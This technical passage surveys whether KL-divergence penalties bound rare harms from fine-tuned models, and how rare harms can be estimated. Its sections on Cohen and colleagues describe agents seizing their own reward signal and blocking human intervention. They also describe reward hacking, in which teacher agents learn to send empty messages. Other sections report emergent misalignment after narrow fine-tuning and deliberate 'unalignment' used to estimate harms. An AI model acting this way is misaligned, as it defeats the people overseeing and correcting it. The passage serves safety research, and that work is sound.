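| General knowledge | Supervised, on the model's own earlier replies | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 points |

In one study, removing the KL penalty (β = 0.05) from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting, except when training Llama models to follow instructions. The study attributes the limited forgetting to training on fresh samples from the current model instead. Supervised training on replies that the model regenerated at the start of each epoch also caused little or no forgetting.

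Two smaller studies found cases where a larger KL went with less forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that more KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction-following on another. Each correlation used only six models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared a supervised model with the same model after further reinforcement learning. The second had the larger KL from the original but retained more of its earlier abilities. It also shared more of the attention heads (small components of the network) that the original used for the new task. They measured KL on the prompts for the old abilities, so KL can rank two models wrongly even when it is measured on the right prompts. The study covers only one model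 family and one task. Its result does not contradict the Pinsker bound, which limits the loss but does not predict it.

Given these correlations, if two runs on the same task reach the same score, the one with the smaller KL is probably the better choice for preserving other abilities. But a correlation across runs doesn't bound how much any one model forgets. A model could match the reference exactly on every new-task prompt, so that the KL on those prompts is zero, and still answer all other prompts with nonsense. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, presumably because a network uses the same weights for many tasks.

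### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Training a chatbot on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it provides a test of whether a KL penalty on one kind of prompt can preserve safe behavior on others.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four fields (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). One defense penalized the KL from the original model on the same training examples. Another added 5% ordinary instruction examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models gave them much lower probability than the aligned model did. The table gives the share of answers to general questions that an AI judge rated misaligned, which was 0.08% for the original model.

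| Training data | No defense | KL penalty | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

The penalty reduced broad misalignment at least tenfold, even though no bound connects the KL on these examples to answers on general questions. But in three of the four fields, the misalignment rate was still about 20 times the original model's or more. Each result comes from a single run.

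*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Differences in response length largely explained why, in its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. When responses had similar lengths, models could become misaligned, recover and become misaligned again.

The penalty also limited what the models learned from the training data. It reduced the rate of harmful answers to medical questions, which the models had been trained to give, from 52% to 36%, while the selected examples left that rate unchanged. Kaczér and colleagues then tested a harmless but unusual task, simplifying expressions in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Accuracy was 30% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning and at most 1% with the penalty. The penalty did not lower accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language the original model could not answer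 in at all. Accuracy there was 45% with the penalty and 42% without it.

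## What if the reference model only approximates the behavior we trust?

A KL limit keeps the fine-tuned model close to the reference model, which developers train to imitate human writing or real pictures. They usually trust the source (the people or the data) rather than the imitation. An imitation can be accurate on average and still give some probability to outputs that would never come from the source, and reward training can make those outputs common.

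### Why the two distances don't add up

Pretraining makes KL(τ||p) small, where τ is the trusted source and p is the reference model. The penalty keeps KL(q||p) small, where q is the fine-tuned model. Safety needs a small KL(q||τ), which does not follow. Cohen and colleagues show this with a two-outcome example. Suppose people, the trusted source, never take a certain harmful action, but the reference takes it 0.5% of the time. Then KL(τ||p) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. If fine-tuning changes nothing, KL(q||p) is zero, but KL(q||τ) is infinite because q sometimes does what people never do. This couldn't happen with an ordinary distance, since the distance from q to τ would be at most the distance from q to p plus the distance from p to τ. KL divergence doesn't satisfy this triangle inequality.

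Writing out the logarithms shows what is missing:

KL(q||τ) = KL(q||p) + E_q[ ln( p(x)/τ(x) ) ].

The last term measures how much the reference overestimates the source's probabilities, averaged over the fine-tuned model's outputs. Pretraining limits the log-ratio only on average over the source's outputs, which rarely include those the reference overestimates most.

Even a finite overestimate can matter. Suppose people take the harmful action once in a trillion times and the reference takes it once in 10,000. KL(τ||p) is only about 0.0001 nats. A model within 10 nats of the people could take the action at most 39% of the time, but a model within 10 nats of the reference could take it every time, because that requires only 9.2 nats.

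Imitation errors also add up over a long reply. If the reference's divergence from human writing averages 0.01 nats per token, KL(τ||p) is 5 nats for a 500-token reply. A divergence of 5 nats does not by itself rule out a reference that gives 99.3% of its probability (1 − e⁻⁵) to replies that no person would write.

### The same mismatch in diffusion models

A diffusion model's training loss measures the average error of its score network on noisy versions of real pictures. Jain and Zhang (2025), in *A Sharp KL-Convergence Analysis for Diffusion Models under Minimal Assumptions*, use this average error to bound KL(data||model), with extra terms for the starting noise and the finite number of steps. (In their theorem, "data" means real data with a little noise added.)

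Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, bound the opposite direction, KL(model||data), by half the squared score error averaged along the model's own paths rather than the data's. They prove that the two averages agree up to constant factors when the errors are small, so a sufficiently accurate model is close to the data in both directions. They note that the number of examples needed for such accuracy may grow exponentially with the dimension of the data.

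Fine-tuning then sends the sampler along new paths. Let D be the path distribution of an ideal sampler for the real data, and let e be the error in the reference's drift compared with that sampler. If all samplers share the same starting distribution and noise level, the path-space formula gives

KL(Q||D) = ½ E_Q[ ∫ |u + e|²/σ² dt ].

The error e now counts wherever the control u steers the sampler, including states that real data almost never reach.

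In the one-dimensional example, suppose the real data follow N(0, 1) except that they never exceed 3. The reference, N(0, 1), imitates them very closely, with a KL(data||model) of 0.00135 nats. The constant control of √2 has a path KL of 1 nat from the reference, and 5.6% of its outputs exceed 3. The KL of its output distribution from the real data is infinite because the real data never exceed 3.

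### Why more data may not help

Cohen and colleagues prove that an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction does not eventually rule out everything people never do, even with more training data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations and gives each an initial weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of programs that predict the demonstrations well, and takes a weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

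Consider an event that has never happened before but is easy to describe, such as the agent's first access to a company's bank account. The proof has four steps:

1. Every program has a twin that makes the same predictions until the event, and afterward acts to get nearly the maximum reward.
2. The twin is at most Δ bits longer. Those bits describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for, and include the code for planning. The twin therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
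3. Until the event, both programs make identical predictions, so no demonstration can favor one over the other. The ratio of their weights stays the same, however many demonstrations the imitator sees.
4. Together, the twins hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of later actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking plan gives it.

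The KL of the reward-seeking plan from the imitator is therefore at most Δ·ln 2 nats, or 69 nats for Δ = 100, no matter how long the agent acts. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which makes the limit about twice as large.) The fourth step holds for every sequence of actions, so Δ·ln 2 also limits the max-divergence. Replacing KL with a stricter Rényi divergence would therefore not exclude the plan at that budget.

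An agent can also save its budget. It can copy the imitator exactly until the event, at no KL cost, and then switch.

More demonstrations help only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof counts reaching a particular time step as an event, and some extremely distant time steps, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. No real agent will run for that long, so the result is less worrying than it sounds. Their comparison with self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets, is more persuasive.

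### How far the theorem is from real models

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and a neural network doesn't contain an explicit twin for every way of imitating people. Cohen and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. They accept that the theorem might still not apply in practice, so they ran an experiment.

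The theorem matters for safety only if the agent can find a nearly optimal plan and nearly maximal reward is harmful. The main example of such harm is an agent that takes control of its own reward signal and stops people from intervening. An agent too weak to find such a plan could stay harmless even with a large KL budget.

Nobody has calculated Δ for a realistic case. Cohen and colleagues call the planning code's part of Δ small, but even a compact planner could take hundreds of bits. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats, far more than a chatbot typically uses in one reply. Spread over a million actions, though, it would average 0.0007 nats per action.

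### The teacher that learned to say nothing

In the experiment, a language model played a teacher talking to a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, was both the teacher's reference model and the student. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. An episode ended after 256 tokens.

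Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Once the teacher found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter, and raising it stopped the teacher from learning at all. They then built a total KL budget into the network, which outputs at each token how much of the remaining budget to use. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it had learned too little.

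The teachers learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to reply with empty messages too, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so an episode could contain many of them, each adding to the reward. The 20-nat teachers also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat teachers could not force silence every time, but they used most of their budget trying to.

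GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher with less reward training:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

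The result supports part of the theory, because the reference model gave a simple behavior unlike a human's enough probability for reward training to find it and make it common. But silence is simple regardless of the reward it earns, so the experiment did not test whether reward-maximizing plans are simple in general. The setup may also have made silence easier to sustain, because the student almost always chose its most likely next token.

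The teachers' distance from real human conversation is also uncertain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the 10-nat teachers are probably more than 10 nats from the human source. The frequency alone implies this only for a teacher that always falls silent. If a teacher fell silent in half its conversations, the human frequency would have to be below about one in two billion to guarantee a distance of more than 10 nats.

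A reader on the forum LessWrong compared the result in Cohen and colleagues' paper to adversarial examples, images that an attacker changes slightly to fool a classifier. In both cases, an optimizer exploits a flawed score while staying close to something normal.

### Total budget or budget per token?

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the teachers on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as in the shorter episodes with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though a lower KL per token might be expected to make the teachers behave more like the base model.

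The teachers' first few empty messages account for much of the KL because they are unlikely under the reference model. After that, the transcript already contains a run of empty messages, so the reference model predicts more of them. A longer episode therefore adds more silent turns but very little KL.

This also limits the earlier result that KL per token can be the right measure for averages over a long reply. That calculation assumed independent tokens. The share of empty messages is also an average, but early messages change the probabilities of all later ones.

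A fixed penalty weight has the same weakness, because the reward for a new pattern of behavior can grow with the length of the episode while its KL divergence barely changes. At β = 0.04, a switch that adds 20 nats of KL lowers the objective by 0.8, less than the reward for two empty replies. This may be why the fixed penalty failed in the first attempts. A limit on the average KL per token would not prevent such a switch either, because an agent could use nearly all of the KL allowed for the episode on a single early decision.

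### An imitator that asks for help

A possible remedy is to use a reference that never overestimates the source's probabilities. The extra term in the identity at the start of this section then cannot be positive, so KL(q||τ) is at most KL(q||p). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed an imitator with this property. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the leftover probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

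Suppose two models are equally plausible:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reply | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Detailed reply | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| Harmful action | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.20 |

If Model 1 is correct, people never take the harmful action. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the models' probabilities, so it still gives the action some probability, and a fine-tuned model can take the action every time with a KL of 3.7 nats. If the reference instead uses the lowest probability that any of the models assigns, the harmful action has probability zero, and a fine-tuned model with any chance of taking it has infinite KL.

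To choose the plausible models, the imitator ranks all candidates by current weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out of the plausible set is at most α/w. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as long as the true model stays in the set, every KL budget relative to this pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as the same budget relative to the demonstrator.

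The guarantee removes the danger from imitation errors, but all the worst cases of the binary KL bound still apply, where ε is the demonstrator's own rate of harm. It also requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidate models, an assumption that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many realistic settings. The fine-tuned agent may also have to ask for help, because there may be no complete policy with a small KL from the minimum.

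The probability θ_t that the agent asks for help at step t provably goes to zero, because the expected sum of θ_t³ over all time is finite. The total number of questions can still grow without limit. For example, if θ_t = 1/√t, the sum of the cubes is finite, but the agent asks roughly 2,000 questions on average in the first million steps.

In one experiment, the imitator had to imitate a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with 531,441 candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If all models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about 10⁵⁰, so the proven rate does not explain the good performance.

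Even a perfect version of the constraint would restrict what an agent can achieve. A LessWrong reader objected that people might happily reward an agent for curing malaria even if it took steps they wouldn't take themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behavior could limit superhuman performance. They aim for an agent that is "decently superhuman" and avoids catastrophe.

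### Attempts to make it practical

The pessimistic imitator is intractable for anything like a language model because it has to track the weights of an enormous number of models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small ensemble of trained models might stand in for the plausible set. They hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. Taking the minimum over the ensemble does not remove a mistake that all its members share.

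*CubeDAgger* (2025) describes an earlier robotics method, EnsembleDAgger, that uses a simpler form of the idea. EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of a robot's policy and treats a situation as safe only if the copies roughly agree and their average action is close to the expert's. It uses two chosen thresholds instead of minimum probabilities, so the pessimistic imitator's guarantee does not cover it.

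In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is too different from those it has seen, rather than relying on Bayesian weights. They assume that what is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones. They prove that both the rate of questions and the average shortfall from the mentor's reward go to zero, even when mistakes are irreversible. However, the bound on the average shortfall can shrink slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, it shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps, so with n = 10, a million steps reduce it by only about half.

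*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes the closest analogue for generative models. The method draws an output from one of k models, chosen at random, and tends to reject it if some of the other models give it a much lower probability. After R rejections, it gives no output. For any definition of harm, the probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average probability of one across the s safest models, even if we don't know which models those are. With s = 1 and R = 1, the method gives each output the lowest probability that any model gives it, as the pessimistic imitator does for actions.

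Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. With s = 2, the method never returned one of these pictures. It gave no output for 37% of prompts at R = 1 and always gave one at R = 4. The test was easy because the bad source gave its own picture probability 1 and all others 0. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tracks how often the method accepts outputs and excludes models that it identifies as unsafe for a task.

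Long text is much harder for the sampler because even harmless language models can give the same long reply very different probabilities. The overlap between their distributions may shrink exponentially with length, in which case the sampler would refuse almost every time. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better for short, constrained answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas, and mostly leave increasing the overlap to future work.

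## Can we measure the KL and the rare harms it is meant to limit?

Any guarantee from a KL budget depends on the KL that training reached. Developers can estimate this average fairly well from samples, but they can learn almost nothing about rare outputs from the estimate. Estimating the rate of rare harms directly is usually better. Researchers did this in 2026 for some artificial events as rare as one in a billion.

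### Estimating the KL

The plain Monte Carlo estimate of the KL is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over n replies sampled from the fine-tuned model. It is correct on average, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the log-ratio divided by √n. A small batch can give a negative estimate, although the true KL is never negative.

Many RLHF libraries prevent negative KL estimates by adding p(x)/q(x) − 1 to each log-ratio, where p is the reference model and q is the fine-tuned model. The added term averages zero and makes every sample's contribution at least zero. But p(x)/q(x) is very large for replies that the reference often gives and the fine-tuned model almost never does. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that the estimate's variance can then be unbounded. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), GRPO puts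 this estimate directly into its training loss, which gives a biased gradient of the KL.

Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that uses more of what the models compute. At each position in a sampled reply, both models assign a probability to every possible next token. One can therefore calculate the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, add up these values over the reply and average the totals over all sampled replies. Statisticians call this step Rao–Blackwellization. The result is never negative, is correct on average, and has a variance no higher than the plain estimator's. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews and compared the estimators on 512 prompts, with one reply per prompt:

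| Estimator | Average estimate (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| Log-ratio plus p/q − 1 | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Exact KL at each token | 6.76 | 0.11 |

They attribute the low average in the second row to numerical instability. Using the exact KL at each token halves the plain estimator's variance, as doubling the number of replies would.

The sum of squared controls does the same for diffusion models. Each step contributes the exact KL between two Gaussians, so the estimate leaves out the random noise term in Girsanov's formula. In the one-dimensional example with a constant control of √2, the plain estimator needs 20,000 paths for a standard error of 0.01 nats, while the sum of squared controls gives exactly 1 nat from a single path.

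### Why rare harms barely change the estimate

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a harmful reply from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ but doesn't change the relative probabilities among harmful replies or among harmless ones. The KL from the reference model is then about 0.0008 nats. A sample of 1,000 replies from the fine-tuned model has a 9.5% chance of containing a harmful one. If it contains none, the average log probability ratio, which is the simplest estimate of the KL, is −0.0001. If it contains one, the estimate is about eleven times too high.

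If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 2 nats, developers need about six million replies to reduce the standard error to 0.0008 nats. Even then, they could not tell whether 0.0008 nats of the KL came from a harm or from an ordinary change to the model, such as slightly different punctuation.

Computing the exact KL at each token helps if a single token at a common position decides whether the reply is harmful. Every sampled reply then includes that token's contribution, even if the model chose a different one. It helps much less if the harm requires an unusual series of tokens, because a sampled reply must first contain the unusual beginning of that series. Diffusion has the same problem. In the one-dimensional example, the control that produces this increase with the smallest path KL starts at about 0.0006 and becomes large on only a few paths in 10,000.

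A stricter divergence reflects the change but is harder to measure. In this example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 0.69 nats, over 800 times the KL. Almost all of it comes from the rare harmful outputs, so an estimate from 1,000 replies would be near zero nine times out of ten.

### A limit on what samples can show

Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) study a general version of this problem in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*. An evaluator knows two candidate models exactly and has samples from an unknown true distribution. The evaluator must choose the candidate with the smaller KL(truth||model), or one whose KL is at most a fixed multiple of the other's plus a small error. They prove that no fixed number of samples is enough for every true distribution and every pair of candidates, however large the multiple. The same is true of every Rényi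 divergence of order above 1.

The proof uses two models that agree except on two rare outputs. One model gives the first output probability η and the second ηe^{−M}, and the other swaps these probabilities. The KL between the models is about ηM. With η = 10⁻⁶ and M = ten million, the KL is 10 nats, yet 1,000 samples have only a 0.1% chance of containing either output. An evaluator given 1,000 samples from one of the models can therefore do little better than guess which model produced them.

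In the KL penalty, the fine-tuned model q takes the place of the truth and the reference p that of a candidate. The theorem does not carry over exactly, because developers can calculate q(x) as well as p(x). But a sample-based estimate uses those probabilities only for the sampled outputs, so it can still miss rare outputs.

Rare replies are less of a problem for estimating the KL in practice than the theorem suggests. If no token's log-ratio exceeds 50 nats, a 500-token reply has a log-ratio of at most 25,000 nats. Replies with a total probability of one in a million can then add at most 0.025 nats to the KL. A sample that misses these replies may therefore still estimate the KL well enough, but it won't show any harm they cause.

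Aiyer and colleagues also prove that samples are enough to estimate the average of any bounded test, such as a classifier that marks each reply as harmful or harmless.

### Counting harmful replies

If n independent replies contain no harm, the harm rate δ is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which follows from solving (1 − δ)ⁿ = 0.05. Showing that a harm is rarer than one in a million therefore takes about three million harmless replies.

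Testing the fine-tuned model directly can still be much more informative than knowing its KL. Suppose a million replies from the reference contain no harm, and we know that the fine-tuned model's KL is exactly 0.1 nats. The reference's harm rate is then below 3×10⁻⁶, and the binary KL bound limits the fine-tuned model's harm rate to 1.35%. About 220 harmless replies from the fine-tuned model would establish the same limit, even if we didn't know the KL.

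Small tests miss many rare harms, however. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they always output the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

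Those figures depend on an automated judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. Estimating very rare harms requires a judge whose false alarms are rarer than those harms.

### Importance sampling

To find rare harms with fewer samples, one can sample from a modified model m that produces them more often, then correct for the difference. This is importance sampling, and m is called the proposal. Each harmful reply counts as q(x)/m(x) instead of 1:

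δ ≈ (1/n) Σ 1_A(x_i)·q(x_i)/m(x_i), with each x_i drawn from m.

The estimate is correct on average if m can produce every harmful reply that q can. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split its variance into two parts:

(δ²/n)·[ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ].

Here r is the harm's probability under the proposal. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two models distribute probability among the harmful replies. It equals exp(D₂) − 1, where D₂ is the order-2 Rényi divergence of q_A from m_A, the two models' distributions conditional on a harmful reply.

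Estimating the rate of a one-in-a-million harm with a standard error of 10% of the true rate takes 100 million replies with ordinary sampling. With a proposal that produces the harm half the time, it takes only 100 replies if χ² is zero. χ² is zero only if the proposal multiplies the probability of every harmful reply by the same factor, as the worst-case model under a KL budget also does.

With a poor proposal, an estimate can look precise but be wrong. Suppose the harm happens in two equally common ways, but 99.99% of the proposal's harmful replies use the first way. Then χ² is about 2,500, and a sample of 1,000 harmful replies has a 90% chance of missing the second way. If it does, the estimate is about half the true rate, and the sample gives no sign of the error.

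*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a related rule that the required sample size is roughly exp(KL(target||proposal)). Here the target is q conditioned on the harm. In ordinary sampling the proposal is q itself, so the KL is ln(1/δ) and the rule gives the usual 1/δ.

Angell and colleagues build their proposals by adding to the model's internal activations a vector that makes harmful answers more likely. The modified model can write only the first few tokens before the original model takes over. This suits chatbots whose refusals depend mainly on how the reply begins. It also keeps the correction factors small, because later tokens do not affect them. For harm rates down to about 10⁻⁴, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. The researchers also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the harm rate by several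 orders of magnitude, so each estimate applies to only one wording.

### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues train the proposal by changing the model's weights. Their objective rewards a signal associated with the rare event and penalizes the KL from the original model. This has the same form as KL-regularized fine-tuning, but its purpose is to make the event common. The penalty discourages the proposal from concentrating on a few ways of producing the event. They chose KL partly because estimates of χ² from small samples are far too low when the proposal misses some of those ways.

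They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (about 2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of a particular token in a short continuation of "Once upon a time". They could verify the probabilities of these token events, down to 10⁻⁹, by adding up the chance the original model gave the token at each position until it first appeared. This works even if the token never appears in the sample.

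The table shows results for 10-token continuations by GPT-2 Small. Each sample count is the number needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples after training | Gain, including training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token (average of ten) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750× |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1.3×10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
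| The same three, in any order | 3.7×10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| "the", "was", "and", in order | 2.6×10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017× |

The average gain exceeded 800-fold for single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, at all three lengths (up to 50 tokens) and every accuracy level shown. The gain is smaller for combinations of tokens, and for common events the training takes far more computation than it saves. Errors were generally larger on Gemma-2.

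In these tests, the researchers could make one token more common by rewarding its probability directly, but real harms lack such a convenient training signal. For an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes a database, they suggest rewarding the delete command, which is a necessary step. If the signal doesn't cover one way of causing the harm, the proposal may rarely cause it that way, and the estimate will probably be too low. Nobody has verified the method on realistic failures this rare, because their true probabilities are unknown.

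### Estimates without a proposal

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. Their method pauses during generation and groups the unfinished replies by the model's internal activations or by a harm score. It then copies replies in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the replies' weights to keep each group's total weight the same. The estimate is correct on average for any choice of groups, but a poor choice makes it noisy.

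For a toxic story with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, the best grouping was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the harm score alone was less efficient than ordinary sampling. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the estimate.

Iterative Unalignment's 1,750-fold gain is much larger than this twofold gain, but it comes from much rarer and simpler events. For a three-token sequence with a probability of 3×10⁻⁵, Iterative Unalignment's gain was only 1.4-fold once Yang and colleagues included training. Weighted ensembles also let developers change the definition of harm after sampling. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their samples, the average estimate from one version was within 2% of the new rate. Angell and colleagues' method underestimated that rate by 58% because its proposal targeted the old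 definition.

The scoring rule can determine which estimator looks best. Squared relative error favors methods that miss the event, because an estimate of zero has an error of 1 while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. Yang and colleagues instead count how many factors of ten separate the estimate from the truth, which gives a zero estimate infinite error.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets developers choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For a true rate δ and an estimate e, the score is

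∫ (t − δ)/(t + c)^a dt, from t = δ to t = e.

The small constant c keeps the score finite. At a = 1.5, underestimates and overestimates by the same factor receive nearly the same penalty. At a = 2, the penalty is about 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. The paper compared estimators on language models with one to four layers, for rare outputs caused by random inputs. Its own method often scored best when both kinds of error were penalized equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could score best when underestimates were penalized much more. The ranking under heavier penalties for underestimates seems more relevant to catastrophic harms.

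### Reweighting diffusion paths

For a diffusion model, the proposal can be the same sampler with an added control v that pushes paths toward the harm. Girsanov's formula gives each path's density ratio, and the correction factor is the inverse of that ratio. In the one-dimensional example, the reference exceeds 5 with probability 2.9×10⁻⁷. A constant control of 5 makes half the outputs exceed 5. Estimating the reference's probability with a standard error of 10% of its value then takes about 570 paths, compared with 350 million without the control.

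The best control is σ²∇ ln π(t, x), where π(t, x) is the probability that the original sampler will reach the harm from state x at time t. The controlled paths then have the same distribution as the original paths that end in the harm. Each path's correction factor equals the harm's probability, so a single path gives that probability exactly. But this control requires knowing π, whose value at the start is the probability we are trying to estimate.

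Du, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control*, train a network to approximate a similar function for molecules changing between stable states. They use the resulting control to find more of the rare transitions for training. Their largest system was a small protein in water, with thousands of atoms. *A Short Report on Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulation in Diffusions* (2025) uses a simpler approximation to the control and warns that it can require a prohibitive amount of computation in high dimensions.

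This correction does not work for samplers without noise, but one can instead compare the probability densities of the final outputs. Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues did this in *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) for cBottle, a diffusion model that generates atmospheric states. They guided the model toward tropical cyclones near Miami. For each output, they calculated its density with and without guidance by running the sampler backward and tracking how much it compressed or spread nearby states.

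Strong guidance produced a cyclone in almost every sample, but the correction factors varied too widely to be useful. At a tenth of that strength, guidance made cyclones about ten times more common. Under the strictest definition of a cyclone, ordinary sampling found 6 among 4,677 states and guided sampling found 38. The corrected estimate agreed with both ordinary sampling and the historical record. Its relative uncertainty was 34%, compared with 41% for ordinary sampling.

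But each guided sample took 33 times as long, mostly because of the density calculations. Ordinary sampling could reach the same uncertainty with about 45% more samples, in less than a twentieth of the time. The researchers expect guided sampling to compare better for rarer events and with faster density calculations.

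## Which other constraints do bound rare harms?

A limit on KL divergence gives little protection against rare harms because KL divergence is an average, and a few outputs with enormous density ratios barely change it. Limiting the large ratios themselves works much better, but one cannot verify by sampling that such a limit holds, so the most dependable constraints build it into how the model generates outputs.

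### Bounds from stricter divergences

The probability δ of a harmful event A under the fine-tuned model is the reference's average of the density ratio, counted only inside A. For any order a above 1, Hölder's inequality gives

δ = E_p[ 1_A·q/p ] ≤ ( E_p[(q/p)^a] )^{1/a} · ε^{(a−1)/a}.

The first factor equals exp((a−1)D_a/a), where D_a is the Rényi divergence of order a. The bound becomes

δ ≤ ( exp(D_a)·ε )^{(a−1)/a}.

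As a goes to infinity, this bound approaches δ ≤ exp(D_∞)·ε. That limit also follows directly, because no output can become more than exp(D_∞) times as likely.

| Divergence limited | ε = 10⁻⁶, 1 nat | ε = 10⁻⁶, 10 nats | ε = 10⁻⁹, 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 9.5% | 76% | 52% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.16% | 15% | 0.47% |
| Rényi, order 10 | 0.00098% | 3.2% | 0.0064% |
| Max-divergence | 0.00027% | 2.2% | 0.0022% |

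If the harm is a thousand times rarer under the reference model, the max-divergence limit falls a thousandfold and the order-2 limit about 32-fold, but the KL limit falls by only about a third.

A limit on a Rényi divergence of finite order still allows large relative increases in rare harms. To rule out a tenfold rise from one in a million, an order-2 limit must be below about 0.00008 nats, while a max-divergence limit of 2.3 nats is enough. Dupuis and colleagues had a similar problem when they bounded how fast the log-probability of a rare event changes with a model's parameters. For an event of probability ε, a bound that uses only a variance grows like 1/√ε, so they replaced it with one that uses all the moments.

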